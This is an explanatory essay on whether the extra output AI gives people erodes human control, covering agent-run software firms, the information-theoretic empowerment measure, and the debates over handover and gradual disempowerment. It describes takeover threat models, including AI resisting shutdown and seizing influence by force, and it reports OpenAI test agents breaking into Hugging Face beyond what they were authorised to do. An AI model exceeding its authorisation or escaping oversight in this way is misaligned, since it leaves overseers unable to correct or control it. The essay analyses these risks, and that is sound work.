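# Whether more leverage from AI erodes human control, and under what conditions

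## What leverage and control mean, and how one can grow while the other shrinks

Artificial intelligence lets one person accomplish far more than their working hours used to allow. People working on AI safety and AI governance disagree about how this affects human control. Someone who gets more done through AI may also decide more of what happens, or may end up nominally in charge of results they neither chose nor understand. The question applies to individual workers, firms and governments, and in the extreme case to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The effect is easiest to observe in software development at the moment, because programmers were among the first to give whole tasks to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own.

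*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes Cindori, a Mac app company that Oskar Groth runs alone. From January to early September 2026 he coordinated his agents by hand, and his app Backdrop gained 363 commits (saved batches of code changes). He then added an orchestrator, an agent that writes no code but starts other agents, assigns their work and brings him questions. In the two weeks from the end of September, Backdrop gained 2,028 commits, more than in the previous five years. Another of his apps, Sensei, had 662 pull requests (proposed changes that normally wait for someone to review them) in five days. In Groth's system, a fresh agent does the review, and Groth gets a digest each morning of whatever needs his attention.

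Commits are a poor measure of useful work. Groth used to spend a day or more on something before committing it, so the roughly hundredfold rise in the weekly rate overstates the gain, though there clearly was one. But at 662 changes in five days, someone who did nothing but read them for ten hours a day would have about four and a half minutes for each. A developer in that position could easily ship ten times as much as before while being able to explain only a tenth of it.

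Cindori is not unusual. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes Grimm, an investment fund's in-house tool that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of the AI model Claude at once. It recommends that programmers stop writing code and manage instead. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described the stages developers go through in adopting these tools. They start by asking a chatbot questions. Later, an agent writes more code than they do, and at the newest stage "you don't read the code".

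### Leverage, and the parts of control

Leverage is how much a person or group brings about per hour of their own effort and attention. By that definition Groth's leverage rose steeply, however much or little he knows about the code. Some programmers use the word more strictly. The weblog *information overload* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Binshtok on the blog of the software company Vercel. He writes that "leveraging" AI means knowing exactly how the code behaves and owning its risks, while "relying" on it means assuming that code which passes its tests is ready to ship. That is a sensible rule for a team, but it would settle by definition a question that the broader meaning leaves open. A person who loses track of the work no longer has leverage in Binshtok's sense, so leverage could never reduce anyone's control.

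Control is the ability to set the goal, know what the system is doing, and change or stop it in a way that affects the outcome.

Of these abilities, setting the goal is the one people best keep when they delegate. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports on the team behind Kiro at Amazon's cloud business AWS, where Kathy Kam, a director of engineering, sees the work moving towards planning and design decisions at the start. The Kalzumeus essay describes steering Grimm with standing orders in ordinary English, for instance to batch small fixes every few hours. But a one-sentence goal leaves most choices open. *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions* (Martinelli, 2026) discusses programmer Adam Tornhill's estimate that running five agents in parallel leaves the user with closer to fifty tasks than five. If the user doesn't make the decisions inside those tasks, the agents will. Martinelli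 proposes settling most of them in a written specification before the agent starts, but this takes human hours and so loses some of the leverage.

Knowledge is harder to maintain. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026) argue in *The Friction Is Your Judgment* that agents can produce code faster than teams can understand it. They recommend explicit boundaries, mechanical checks, and human review concentrated where speed creates risk. This is good advice, though people who follow it will still leave much of the code unread.

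A developer can stop every agent in a second and restore an earlier version of the program, but picking the right version is harder. The developer has to find out which of several hundred changes caused the problem and which later work depends on it. The definition of control includes the words "so that the outcome follows" because the ability to stop the agents gives little control to someone who cannot tell when to stop them or what will still work afterwards.

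People can have one of these abilities without the others. An airline passenger watching the seat-back map knows where the plane is heading but can't change its course. Leverage and control can also rise together, at least with some machines. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future gives the example of a bicycle, which adds to what the rider can do and leaves the rider completely in control. With an AI agent, the essay argues, it can be unclear whether the user, the agent or the company that deployed it is in control.

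### Seizure, handover and ceding

People can lose control to AI through seizure, in which a system acts against the wishes of both its makers and its users, resists shutdown, gathers resources, and reaches a point where no one can correct it. They can also choose a handover, deliberately giving AI the final say in one field or over society as a whole. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule permanently, and benevolently if all went well. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other.

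The remaining way is ceding. To cede a decision is to let a system's choice stand without the knowledge, time or practical ability to overrule it, whether or not anyone meant to. A developer who lets an agent name the variables in a program has delegated that decision but not ceded it, because the developer can easily spot a bad name and change it. But if the same developer reads all of the agents' changes in the first week, only the long ones in the second, and by the fifth only those that the orchestrator flags, then the orchestrator, itself an agent, is choosing which changes the developer gets to decide on. Nobody chose this arrangement at any one moment, and the agents may have done excellent work throughout. The developer still has the formal authority to refuse any change, but practical control has gradually shifted to whoever has the information.

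Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew a similar distinction in a November 2026 interview, saying that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, as reported in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The accidental kind of loss can happen across a whole society. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) warn in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that human control can erode through many transfers, each of them unremarkable. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens on a large scale, meaning that humanity loses influence over its economy, states and culture step by step, without any seizure of power.

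Ceding is also the most plausible way for leverage to grow while control shrinks, because leverage itself contributes to ceding. As a person gets more done through AI, they can review a smaller share of it.

### Control in bits

Can one put a number on any of this? A partial answer comes from robotics and artificial life. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general measure of how much control an animal or robot has, one that would not need redesigning for every task. They borrowed it from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's actions as a message, the world as a noisy telephone line, and what the agent later perceives as the message received. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that the actions could carry to the later perceptions:

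E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's action, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before knowing the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after knowing it. The difference measures how much the action determines the outcome, and "max" means choosing the action probabilities that make this difference largest. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An agent whose actions change nothing it senses has zero bits. Perfect choice among N outcomes gives log₂ N bits, so exact control over which of eight places a load ends up in gives 3 bits.

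A hypothetical machine A moves a one-tonne load left or right, exactly as the operator orders. Before the order, the two directions are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After the order, no uncertainty remains, so the operator's empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Machine B moves a thousand tonnes, but it moves them in the ordered direction only 60% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The uncertainty left after an order is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.971 bits, so the operator's empowerment is 1 − 0.971, or about 0.03 bits.

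An operator who switches from machine A to machine B gains a thousandfold in tonnes but loses about 97% of the control, because the calculation of control doesn't include tonnage. Obedience 60% of the time gives little control because it is only slightly better than a coin toss, which would give none. The example depends heavily on the 60% figure. At 99% obedience, machine B would give its operator 0.92 bits of control, and most people would happily take the trade.

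The developer's case is less clear-cut than that of the machines. Suppose a developer's work used to involve ten yes-or-no choices a day, and the developer made all of them, which is 10 bits of control. With agents, there are a hundred such choices a day. The developer still makes ten, and the other ninety are settled without regard to what the developer wants. The developer still has 10 bits of control, but that is now a tenth of the total instead of all of it. Whether the amount or the share matters depends on whether the ninety choices can spoil the ten. They may not if they concern separate products. In a single program, where one part can break another, the ninety act as noise on the developer's own choices, and the case becomes more like machine B.

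The measure's largest gap is that it doesn't account for whether the outcomes matter to anybody. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a small constructed world in which a person has three moves and one of four goals. In one version, the person has a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. At each move they can flip one switch or leave the board alone. These eight options give 3 bits of empowerment per move, or 9 bits over three moves. In the other version, the switches are frozen and the person can reach whichever of the four goals they hold. This allows only thirteen distinguishable histories (four goals, each reached at one of three moves, plus never reaching any), so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment would therefore pick the useless board, which is a difficulty for researchers who hope to train AI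 to empower people.

A second example in the same paper concerns the role of knowledge. It starts with an interface that, 90% of the time, delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues, then rewires it so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. An observer could still learn 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing, the same as before, but the person now never gets that goal. Similarly, if Machine A's levers were secretly crossed, it would still score a full bit, but an operator who did not know would send every load the wrong way.

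Such cases are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures across 50,000 randomly generated situations in which every outcome was a possible goal for someone. Rankings by empowerment and by how well people could attain their goals agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. One way to fix this is to count only the features of the future that the agent seeks to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition. Another is to stop measuring in bits and instead estimate how likely the person would be to reach each goal on a list if they tried. That is closer to the everyday meaning of control, though someone still has to decide which goals to list.

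Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly. Similarly, when a developer's agents make changes whose effects the developer never notices, those changes add to the developer's leverage but not to their empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, makes explicit that the measure also concerns only potential influence. A theoretical power to reject any of 662 changes therefore counts in full, unless the calculation is restricted to actions that fit into a working day.

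### The hope that superintelligence will feel like leverage

Many people who build or use AI hope that superintelligence will feel like gaining leverage and not like losing control. That hope can mean several things, and people switch between these meanings.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected that very capable AI would let one person get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and called this a striking change. Cindori suggests that for some kinds of work the change has arrived early. But this forecast is about leverage, and it could come true in full whether human control grew or shrank.

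The sentence can be read as a design goal for developers. The nearest official version is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, which says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. OpenAI uses "empowerment" in its everyday sense, not the mathematical one, but the switchboard example applies to that sense too, because people can be given a great many options and very little of what they want.

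The sentence can also serve as a test. If living with AI starts to feel like losing control, something has gone wrong. The feeling is some evidence of lost control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high. But people probably feel that kind of frustration only when they notice that their actions have failed. Someone who reads a cheerful morning digest of work they never inspected has little reason to feel frustrated, so the test is weakest for ceding.

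People hold four positions on how leverage affects control. The first is that leverage strengthens control, because people with more means can get more of what they want and can use AI to monitor AI. The second is that leverage erodes control because people cede it, even if nobody seizes it. The third is that handing decisions over to AI can be right. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has repeatedly favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI once it far surpasses human intelligence, while wanting people to stay in charge in many other cases. Anthropic replied that he has often argued publicly for human control, and Amodei has since denied supporting a handover of society. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, does not accept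 the denial. The fourth position is that control survives only if AI's capability stays within some limit. OpenAI's statement leans this way, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, goes further, saying that the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover, and is not at least as bad, is not to build superintelligence.

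## The view that leverage from AI strengthens human control

The hope that computers would give people more control dates back at least to 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had kept a record of his working hours for the paper and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, converting figures so that he could compare them, and plotting graphs. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he was choosing what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. A machine that took over that work would let him choose problems on their merits. Licklider wanted people to set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

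Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* for improving a person together with their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much the tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow and clumsy. He asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything better. This line of thought became known as the augmentation tradition, and most people who now expect AI to strengthen human control repeat some part of it. They tend to leave out Licklider's forecast that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work. He thought the partnership was for the years before then, which might number "10 or 500".

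The tradition acquired its politics in California in the 1970s. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, recalls the hobbyists who disliked the mainframes of companies such as IBM and wanted small, cheap machines that would spread power around. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. The writer would like AI to go the same way, but admits that the technology is moving in the other direction, because AI gets more intelligent with more computing, data and electricity, so it ends up in ever larger data centres. Someone who rents an AI agent depends on a company to keep it running and leave it unchanged, whereas the owner of an Apple II could open the case.

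### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began promoting "personal superintelligence" in 2025 and defended it in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that with more powerful tools, "each person will become more capable of shaping the future ...". Everyone would have an agent that knows their goals and works for them around the clock. His own agent flags interesting information and monitors his sleep. It also plans a recipe each weekend for his daughter, who loves baking, and orders the ingredients.

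Zuckerberg's examples leave him with different amounts of control. He and his daughter can taste the cake, so they find out the same afternoon if the recipe is bad. An agent that flags interesting information is much harder to judge, because its user doesn't see what it passed over. Zuckerberg also remarks that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, whereas the number of valuable things superintelligence could invent for them is unlimited. He means this as a promise of leverage, but the person's limited capacity to ask questions also limits how many of those inventions they can check.

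Zuckerberg's argument about safety concerns the balance of power between people. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more money and skill. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everybody. He sees no way to align a single system with the opposing values of all humanity.

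This is a reasonable argument against monopoly, but it gives less reason to think the litigants control their lawyers. Two people with evenly matched superintelligent lawyers may both be unable to follow the trial, and may settle on terms neither would have thought of. The lawyers may also be unevenly matched, because Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power to those who want more.

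In *Superagency* (2025), technology investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and writer Greg Beato start from people's capacity to make choices and direct their own lives. They use "superagency" to mean what happens when enough people gain abilities from AI that the effects compound through society and reach people who don't use it. They argue that writing, the printing press, the steam engine, the telephone and the car all met resistance, often for good reasons, but eventually enabled people to do more. They also imagine an England in which the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines, had won. The country soon falls behind its neighbours, and its workers miss out on modern rights as well as modern goods.

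The two recommend designing AI for human agency from the start, releasing it step by step to many kinds of users, and basing rules on what happens rather than on dangers assumed in advance. They want AI to serve as an "informational GPS" that helps people find their way through complicated matters without forcing a direction on them. The comparison is useful because it shows both how people can keep control and where that control is limited. A driver with GPS still picks the destination and can ignore any turn, but most drivers in an unfamiliar city follow every turn and couldn't describe their route afterwards.

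Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, focuses more on what kind of AI to build. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) favours systems that stay within particular domains, such as a medical superintelligence, over one that does everything. In the version printed by Business and Finance, he writes that superintelligence must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". Narrowness would help with this, because doctors could compare a medical system's diagnoses with what later happens to patients, and the system would have no reason to run the hospital's finances. However, his examples also include AI companions that ease "the mental load of daily life", which spans many domains.

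### Refusing the handover

In autumn 2026, several people at the large AI companies began to defend human control, which they saw as under threat from their own industry. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard in October and published a version of the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The title refers to the view that AI will surpass people and then take over the running of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that he despised this view, and that it is the consensus because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they like it.

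Ball seems to be right that the view is common. Mills reported that Ball told Axios it is widespread in AI safety circles and that some people there think it is good. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo had learned that many people there consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence.

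Ball argues against inevitability by pointing to its adherents' poor record. He said that if they had been shown the abilities of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and human disempowerment than there is. He also said he would be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

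The point about jobs is sound, but employment shows only whether firms still want to pay people. A firm may pay someone to approve decisions that an AI system has in effect already made. Cindori, for example, still employs its only human worker, who reads a morning digest. On disempowerment more broadly, Ball offers an impression, and it is hard to see what statistic he could have offered, since nobody counts the decisions people cede to AI.

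Sam Altman took the same side in a post on X in early November. "People should always be in control of the future," he wrote, and the requirement not to cede that control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". He also objected to a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Altman therefore holds that leverage strengthens control only if this condition is met, and OpenAI has since turned the condition into a proposal for limits on capability.

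Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, fits less easily in this camp because he has also given reasons to think its goal may be out of reach. On 22 November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and called for technology that gives all humans more agency. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes the rest of the post, in which Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, or over AI a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. When readers reacted with alarm, Wang answered that the path was not inevitable. He pointed to Meta's months-long delay of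 its Muse model and to Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on self-improving AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

Most of these people make, sell or invest in the systems they describe. Meta alone expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. Zuckerberg ends his essay's case for a balance of power by saying that most other labs build for institutions, so the future will be better for individuals if Meta leads. Mills also reports that some AI leaders worry in private that talk of handing decisions to AI is feeding a public backlash, which gives them a reason to promise human control whether or not they can deliver it. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Altman's condition would be expensive for OpenAI to honour. But there is little sign of that expense so far,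 as OpenAI and Anthropic both went on releasing more advanced models after their chief executives had called for a slower pace.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but reject the picture of it as "a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They think people can keep control of AI through ordinary means.

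"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like people of the distant past but vastly more powerful because of accumulated knowledge and tools, to which AI adds. However well an AI system reasons, the paper argues, it gains no power until somebody connects it to bank accounts, machinery or authority over others, and people can refuse to do so. The paper also doubts that AI can far outdo trained people at everything that matters. Human limits are severe in chess, but it predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than skilled human teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because the difficulty of those tasks comes from the world rather than from the limits of the human brain.

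Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption of AI gives institutions time to notice problems and respond. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on changes in habits, training, law and how organisations are structured. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged whole factories around electric power. Regulation slows adoption further in fields where mistakes kill people.

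They therefore forecast that, as AI takes over mental tasks, more and more jobs will consist of specifying what it should do and monitoring whether it does so. A similar shift happened when industrial machinery took over much manual labour and many people moved to operating and supervising the machines. They expect firms to pay for this work because poorly controlled AI loses them money and exposes them to lawsuits. People can control AI without approving its every action, as engineers already do with machines far faster than themselves, using audits, restricted permissions, automatic cut-outs and formal checks.

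AI can now go far beyond people in mathematics as well as chess, so the list of such fields is longer than the essay suggested. But Wang gives some support to the distinction between intelligence and power. In the same post in which he called the models clearly intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, he listed the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which are the kind of things Narayanan and Kapoor expected to slow adoption. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a bureaucracy that could truly do without people.

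Software is the hard case for this view. It depends little on physical infrastructure, and Groth reorganised his company around an orchestrator in about two weeks, not decades. He directs the work, as the view predicts, but a fresh agent does most of the reviewing. If other fields come to resemble software, AI may take over their supervisory jobs as well.

### The argument in premises

Zuckerberg, Hoffman and Ball would disagree about regulation, but they rely on much the same reasoning:

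- AI widens the range of things a person can bring about.
- People choose which tasks and decisions to delegate to it.
- They can take back what they have delegated.
- So people with AI have at least as much control as they had without it, and usually more.

The reasoning is stronger than it may look, and a little notation shows why. Let O be the set of outcomes a person could reach before AI, O′ the set they can reach with it, and u(o) how much they value an outcome o. If everything in O is still available in O′, then

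max u(o) over O′ ≥ max u(o) over O

A longer menu can't make the best dish on it any worse. Anyone who dislikes what AI offers can go on as before.

However, the inequality concerns only the best outcome available to a person, which may not be the one she gets. For example, an architect working without AI might design a building she values at 10. With AI, she could get one she values at 30, but the agent chooses the floor plan, materials and light, and she values the result at 8. The inequality still holds because 30 is greater than 10, but she is worse off unless she can tell that 8 is less than 10 and can still go back to designing without AI.

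Few dispute that AI gives people more options, although an option adds to control only if it bears on something the person wants, as in the example of the board of useless switches. The disagreement is over the other premises. One is that people choose what to delegate, which depends on whether approving a recommendation still counts as a decision when the system knows more than the person approving it, and on whether AI can help people check work they could not otherwise understand. Another is that people can take a task back, which depends on their keeping the skill to do it and on competitors and customers leaving them free to do it more slowly. In a 2026 lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Philipp Koralus warned that people who lean on AI for higher levels of judgement may become more effective while fewer of their decisions are really their own. He called for "autonomy-preserving intelligence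 augmentation" (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Professor Philipp Koralus delivers a keynote lecture on autonomy and agency*).

A difference between AI and earlier tools weakens the historical evidence for the argument, as its defenders partly admit. People using a printing press or a steam engine chose the means and the smaller goals along the way, but an AI agent makes many of those choices itself. Hoffman and Beato say this capacity to sidestep human decisions sets AI apart. They answer that people should build AI that "works for us and with us", which is more a wish than a reason to expect such AI. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball writes that the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated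 or authorised. Zuckerberg took a different lesson from the incident, that widely available open models had helped to patch the holes.

One argument for this view is that people have long governed other people and organizations that choose their own means. An employee told to increase sales decides whom to call and what to offer. A large firm makes thousands of decisions a day that its shareholders never hear about, but they can still replace the board. Owners, courts and regulators don't need to understand each step, because they can examine accounts, punish fraud and dismiss people. By this reasoning, an AI agent is another kind of subordinate, and a person with fifty of them is like a manager.

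This reply works against the claim that control requires choosing every step. But much of the control over employees and firms depends on the work being done by people, who work at human speed and fear losing their jobs, and some of whom report a crime when ordered to commit one. Ball himself makes this point about governments, whose power has always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. A state with automated police and revenue from data centres would no longer need most of them, and its citizens could lose their influence while continuing to vote. He also doubts that spreading AI as widely as possible would solve this, which puts him at odds with Zuckerberg.

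Ball's remedy is to make high-stakes AI actions traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control. This would restore some of the pressure that employees and managers feel now. It would give a person responsible for fifty agents a strong motive to check the agents' work, but not the time or knowledge to do it.

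## The view that leverage erodes control without anyone seizing it

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose control of machines by being slower than the machines. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He rejected the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He thought people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but might need longer than the machine takes to do it. In that case, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

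A machine doesn't have to be very clever for people to lose control of it. Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. Its programmer chose which features of a position it should consider, and the program adjusted the weight of each feature by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of study, it could beat the programmer. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

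A factory owner today would probably notice the bottles, since counting stock is easy. Wiener's warning applies better to harms that are hard to count, which are the basis of the scenario in *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the one that works, but nobody can use this method to help Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources.

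Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Companies would raise their profits, at first by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them. Police forces would improve the public's sense of security by hiding their own failures. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system grew more complicated, machines would choose the measures too, by trial and error, and human reasoning would have less and less effect on where society was going. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

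The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, which is closer to AI seizing control. Even the first half describes a world in which people have failed to get AI to do what they intend, and Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow decline might be brief, perhaps about a year, before AI took over by force.

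### What economies, states and cultures need people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalise the worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, first released as *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them openly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without people, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. AI can weaken both this open control and the institutions' dependence on people.

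In the economy, firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending shapes what firms produce. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, people who live on wages lose their income and, with it, their influence over production. They also lose their part in business decisions as firms let AI choose suppliers, prices and investments. Such an economy could grow quickly while making less and less of what most people want, because a larger share of purchases would be between firms.

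Kulveit and colleagues argue, as Ball does, that governments depend on people for taxes, administration and defence, and they add lawmaking to the list. Politicians may ask AI which bills to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. They would still vote, but with little independent knowledge of what they were voting for. Officials might come to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". The resulting government could deliver services very competently while leaving its citizens almost no part in running it.

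A less familiar argument concerns culture. People have always made culture as well as consumed it, but AI would produce more of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape what people want. Harmful cultures could also last longer. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. A sect that told its followers to stop farming, for example, soon ran out of food. Once machines do the farming, such a sect can last indefinitely, and a society can adopt ideas that are bad for its members without becoming poorer.

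So far people have been able to use one system to correct another. Voters who dislike what the economy does to them can elect a government that taxes and regulates it, and a protest movement can change what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of human control in one system could also spread to the others. As wages shrink, a government gets more of its revenue from companies that run on AI, and has more reason to listen to them. Those companies can also fund media and political campaigns. People who have grown up taking advice from AI may then see nothing wrong with a government that takes it too, and vote for more of it.

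This is also why the loss could be irreversible. People would need some influence to win back what they had lost, and they might have too little left as workers, taxpayers, voters or customers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, it would be enough for people to depend on the system and have no practical means of changing its direction, even if the AI workers stopped no one.

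This account also doesn't require any AI to be hostile. Suppose a tax office adopts a system that settles appeals in a minute, and taxpayers like it. The office stops training people to hear appeals. Later it lets the system propose changes to the rules, since nobody else knows them as well, and ministers approve the changes because the proposals have always been sensible. Every decision is defensible and the system does what its users ask, but after fifteen years no minister could say what the tax rules are for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many systems. The pathway it models is harsher than this example and ends with people who have lost their jobs and can't afford basic necessities.

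### Ten times the lobbying power

Leverage can rise for everybody without anyone gaining control, because some kinds of influence are relative. Suppose a company wants to build a waste incinerator. Each week it puts 60 hours into lobbying the council, a trade union puts in 20 hours, and a residents' group that opposes the plan also puts in 20. Assume that each party's influence equals its share of all the lobbying the council receives:

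share = kx / (total of kx for all parties + A)

Here x is a party's own hours, k is the factor by which AI multiplies what it can do per hour, and A is lobbying that no person has chosen, such as messages from automated firms pursuing targets that someone set years ago and nobody has reviewed since.

| Situation | Residents | Company | Union | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (k = 1, A = 0) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
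| Everyone does ten times as much | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| The company does forty times as much, the others ten | 7% | 86% | 7% | 0% |
| Everyone does ten times as much, and A = 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

In each of the last three rows, the residents have ten times the leverage they had before, but their share of influence stays the same in one row and falls in the other two. They can commission air-quality studies and answer every technical claim, and they may well feel powerful. Zuckerberg's evenly matched lawyers belong in the second row. They usefully protect the balance between the parties, but they don't give anyone more say. The council now has at least ten times as much to read. It will probably use AI to summarise the submissions, and whoever or whatever writes the summaries gains influence that the formula leaves out.

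The example applies only to contests. If AI makes every hospital ten times better at finding tumours, all patients can gain at once. Even in the incinerator dispute, better studies on all sides might lead the council to a decision that suits everyone. But much of what people mean by control over their society consists of contests over laws, land, attention and public money.

### Nobody steering, or a few owners steering

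The table's last two rows show different ways most people could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear the last, in which institutions drift and nobody controls them. Other writers expect control to go to the few people who own the AI or command the state that regulates it.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) draws on the economics of oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One cause is that a government living on oil doesn't need productive citizens to tax, so it gains little from schools, courts or roads that aren't used to export oil. Drago and Laine think AI that can replace workers would give every government and large firm the same incentive not to invest in people. The incentive could be stronger than with oil, because oil runs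 out and still takes people to pump and guard it. They propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from corporate taxes rose towards such levels elsewhere, mostly because of AI, that would be a sign of the same curse.

Drago and Laine also explain why money would buy more power than it does now. Today, a rich investor who wants a scientific breakthrough has to find talented people, who are rare, hard for outsiders to judge and often unwilling to work on what the investor wants. But anyone who can pay for the computing power can copy an AI scientist. This benefits the investor, while talented people without capital lose the main way outsiders have risen to power. The best default outcome Drago and Laine can see is a world that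 resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where almost nobody can change their position.

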